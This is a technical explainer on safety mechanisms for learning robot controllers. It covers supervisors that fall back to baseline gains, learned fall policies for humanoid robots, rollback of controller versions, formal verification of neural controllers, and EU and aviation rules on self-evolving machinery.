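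A cautious baseline PID controller first ran for one episode to provide a reference value for total squared error. The learner then proposed new gains, which stayed fixed for an episode of 200 one-second steps. At every step, a supervisor added up the squared error so far. If the sum exceeded the baseline's total times a tolerance factor of at least 1, the supervisor restored the baseline gains for the rest of the episode. The resulting poor score made the learner less likely to propose similar gains again.

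Many episodes scored as low as −40 without the supervisor, but none scored below −20 with it, and even the worst supervised episode settled. Both versions converged within 2,000 episodes, which would take 4.6 days on a real process. Lakhani and colleagues report that every "implemented" set of gains was stable, but they count only the gains in force at the end of an episode, not the unstable gains that ran until the supervisor replaced them. A slow process may tolerate that delay, but a walking robot may start to fall before the supervisor acts.

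Their stability proof has the same weakness. It assumes that the baseline makes errors die away exponentially from any starting point within some region, but it doesn't show that the process is still inside that region when the switch happens. On a robot, the monitor has to act while the fallback can still recover the robot. SLowRL's tilt limit, which triggers a recovery policy, is meant to do this.

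A change in the process that degrades the learner's performance can also make the fallback controller unstable. In a second experiment, Lakhani and colleagues gradually raised the process's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a command, from 0.3 to 0.5. The learner's performance dropped and then recovered, but the fixed baseline's performance stayed poor. A calculation from their published model and controller gains attributes this to the baseline loop becoming unstable once the process gain exceeds about 0.38. Beyond that point, a supervisor that switched to the baseline would have made the loop unstable.

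A builder therefore has to test the fallback across the range of changes the robot may encounter. For the example joint, the fixed gains of 100 and 40 would be a reasonable fallback. The fallback should also stay in control for a minimum time, as the baseline did until the end of its episode. Otherwise the supervisor could switch back and forth and cause the instability it is supposed to prevent.

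### Why a balancing robot can't just switch off

Many industrial arms can stop safely by engaging mechanical brakes, but a balancing robot cannot, because it needs its motors to stay upright. If a humanoid balances like a stick with its weight 0.7 metres above the ankles, a small lean doubles about every 0.19 seconds once the motors stop resisting. From a lean of 5 degrees, the robot reaches the ground in roughly a second.

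For such a robot, the final fallback is a controlled fall. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) trained a policy for this on simulated Unitree G1 humanoids. The policy sends targets for all 29 joints to PD loops 50 times a second. The reward penalises excessive torque, joints that hit their end stops, and contact forces, with an extra penalty for forces on the head, torso and pelvis. During training, the researchers disabled hip motors and pushed the robots from all directions, with forces of up to 850 newtons by the end.

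The researchers had to design the reward carefully, because directly rewarding the robot for bracing with its arms made it hold them straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints. With the final policy, the robot spreads its legs to lower its body and bends its arms into a triangle, which distributes the impact over several joints.

The team compared policies under 162 combinations of pushes, walking speeds and motor failures, with about 100 runs of each. To assess damage, they measured the contact force on each body part, the kinetic energy of each part, and how fast joints were moving when they reached the ends of their range. Switching off the motors gave the worst result on all three measures. The learned policy had the lowest contact force and kinetic energy. Holding the initial pose gave the lowest joint speeds at the ends of their range, and it also caused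 lower contact forces than continuing to run the ordinary walking policy.

A researcher pushed over a real G1 while it was walking in place, and the team switched to the falling policy at the same moment. The robot braced itself as it had in simulation. This shows that the behaviour transfers to hardware, but the team published no impact measurements from the real falls. The test is also weak evidence of whether a monitor could detect a fall in time, because the team knew when the fall would start.

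Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, started from five human demonstrations and trained one policy to regain balance, soften a fall and stand back up. As before, cutting the torque produced the largest impacts in simulation, with contact forces on the body above 400 newtons. The full method reduced impacts the most. But its peak force inside the joints was almost the same as with a policy that just followed the demonstrated poses closely (41.2 and 42.4 newtons, with a spread of more than 17).

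The hardware comparison measured how often a G1 robot could stand up but did not measure how hard it landed. On a mat, the policy and the manufacturer's controller both succeeded in all ten attempts. On slippery plastic, the policy succeeded in eight of ten attempts and the manufacturer's controller in seven. An unfamiliar load also makes this fallback less reliable. In simulation, the robot stood up in 76% of trials with a 10 kg payload and 21% with 20 kg.

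Both policies need power, so an emergency stop that cuts it immediately also disables the controlled fall. One solution is to let the robot lower itself and then cut the power, but that delay may be unacceptable if the robot is crushing somebody. Neither policy uses cameras, so neither can avoid falling on a person, and people still need to stay out of reach.

### Keeping and restoring versions

A controller can pass every check during a run and still get worse over weeks. To undo such a change, the builder needs a complete copy of the last good version. The copy should include the policy weights, PD gains, gain limits, the filter's braking value, the scaling of sensor readings and the motor software, because restoring the weights alone could pair them with different PD gains, a combination nobody has tested.

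Continuous gain tuning produces too many versions to approve one at a time, but it is easy to record. Ten gains updated 500 times a second take up 72 megabytes an hour at four bytes per number, so the builder can log every value and save restore points periodically. The most recent restore point may still contain a bad gain. In the Rohrs example, the gain took 23 minutes to climb to its limit, so going back one minute would have restored a gain that was nearly as bad.

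It helps to decide in advance what triggers a rollback. A robot could repeat the same short reference movement every morning and return to the previous version of its controller if the error exceeds a set limit. Rolling back doesn't undo wear, so if a gearbox has loosened since the old version last ran, the robot has to pass the test with that version too before going back to work.

### What formal verification can cover

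While supervisors deal with failures as they happen, formal verification tries to prove beforehand that a class of failures can't happen. If a sensor may be wrong by 0.01 radians, a verification tool passes the whole interval of possible readings through the controller instead of a single reading. It then calculates every state the robot could reach, and repeats this for each step.

A neural network bends these sets into complicated shapes, so the tool encloses them in simpler, slightly larger ones. The excess accumulates until the enclosure includes crashes that could never occur, and the proof fails. The set-based training by Wendl and colleagues keeps the enclosures small by penalizing widely spread outputs. In a navigation task, one tool needed 423 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2 seconds for one trained this way. All four tools they tried could verify the new controller,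 but only two could verify the ordinary one.

Controllers trained against specific attacks resisted those attacks, but their guaranteed worst-case performance was no better than that of standard controllers. However, the set-based variant that tolerated the largest errors was more cautious, and its simulated drone reached the goal more slowly.

The verified tasks are still a long way from controlling a full humanoid. They were a navigation problem, a pendulum and two simplified drones, and the networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. One drone only moved up and down, so two numbers, its height and vertical speed, describe its motion. By comparison, the G1 falling policy takes 92 numbers as input at each step and also uses the last ten steps. According to Wendl and colleagues, current tools don't support the complex dynamics of common reinforcement learning benchmarks. For a simulated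 one-legged hopper, they could only test the controller with attacks.

The proofs also assume known dynamics and bounded errors, so they no longer hold for a payload outside those bounds. Each update to the network's weights requires a new proof. For a robot that adapts, verifying a small, fixed filter is more realistic than verifying the policy whose actions it filters.

### What the rules cover

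The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the current Machinery Directive. A summary of the law, the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of machinery that need assessment by an independent third party. Two concern machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function
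- machines with such systems built in, if the systems haven't been sold separately (the requirement covers only those systems, not the rest of the machine)

A learner that only improves tracking, behind a separate fixed safety filter, therefore probably falls outside both categories, while a filter that uses machine learning to update its own braking limit is probably covered. The boundary is uncertain partly because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". According to the certification company Intertek (2025), the term might cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or it might also cover the far more common models that are trained beforehand and then stay fixed.

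When assessing the risks of a machine with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must consider how it will behave after its sale, including where it will move and what tasks it will do. According to CEMA, a trade association for farm machinery, the machine must also store data each time safety software makes a decision. The law therefore requires some robots to keep a log like the one needed for rollback.

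The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation for high-risk AI systems that are machinery or safety components of machinery. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

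The same law narrows the definition of a safety function, so an AI system that only optimises performance doesn't have one. But any component whose failure endangers people or property still counts as a safety component, so a gain tuner sold purely as a performance feature could qualify if a bad gain would make the arm hit someone.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the wait until 2028. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full during this period. They oblige manufacturers to make machines safe but give less specific guidance on how to do so for AI.

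Aviation authorities draw the line between frozen and learning systems more clearly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and excludes models that learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. Neither document is binding. The binding change in the 2026 EU law is narrower. The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components.

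A drone policy like RAPTOR's would presumably count as frozen under the aviation distinction, because its weights never change even though its behaviour adapts to the drone. A tuner like M-GAPS would be much harder to classify as frozen, because it changes gains in flight.
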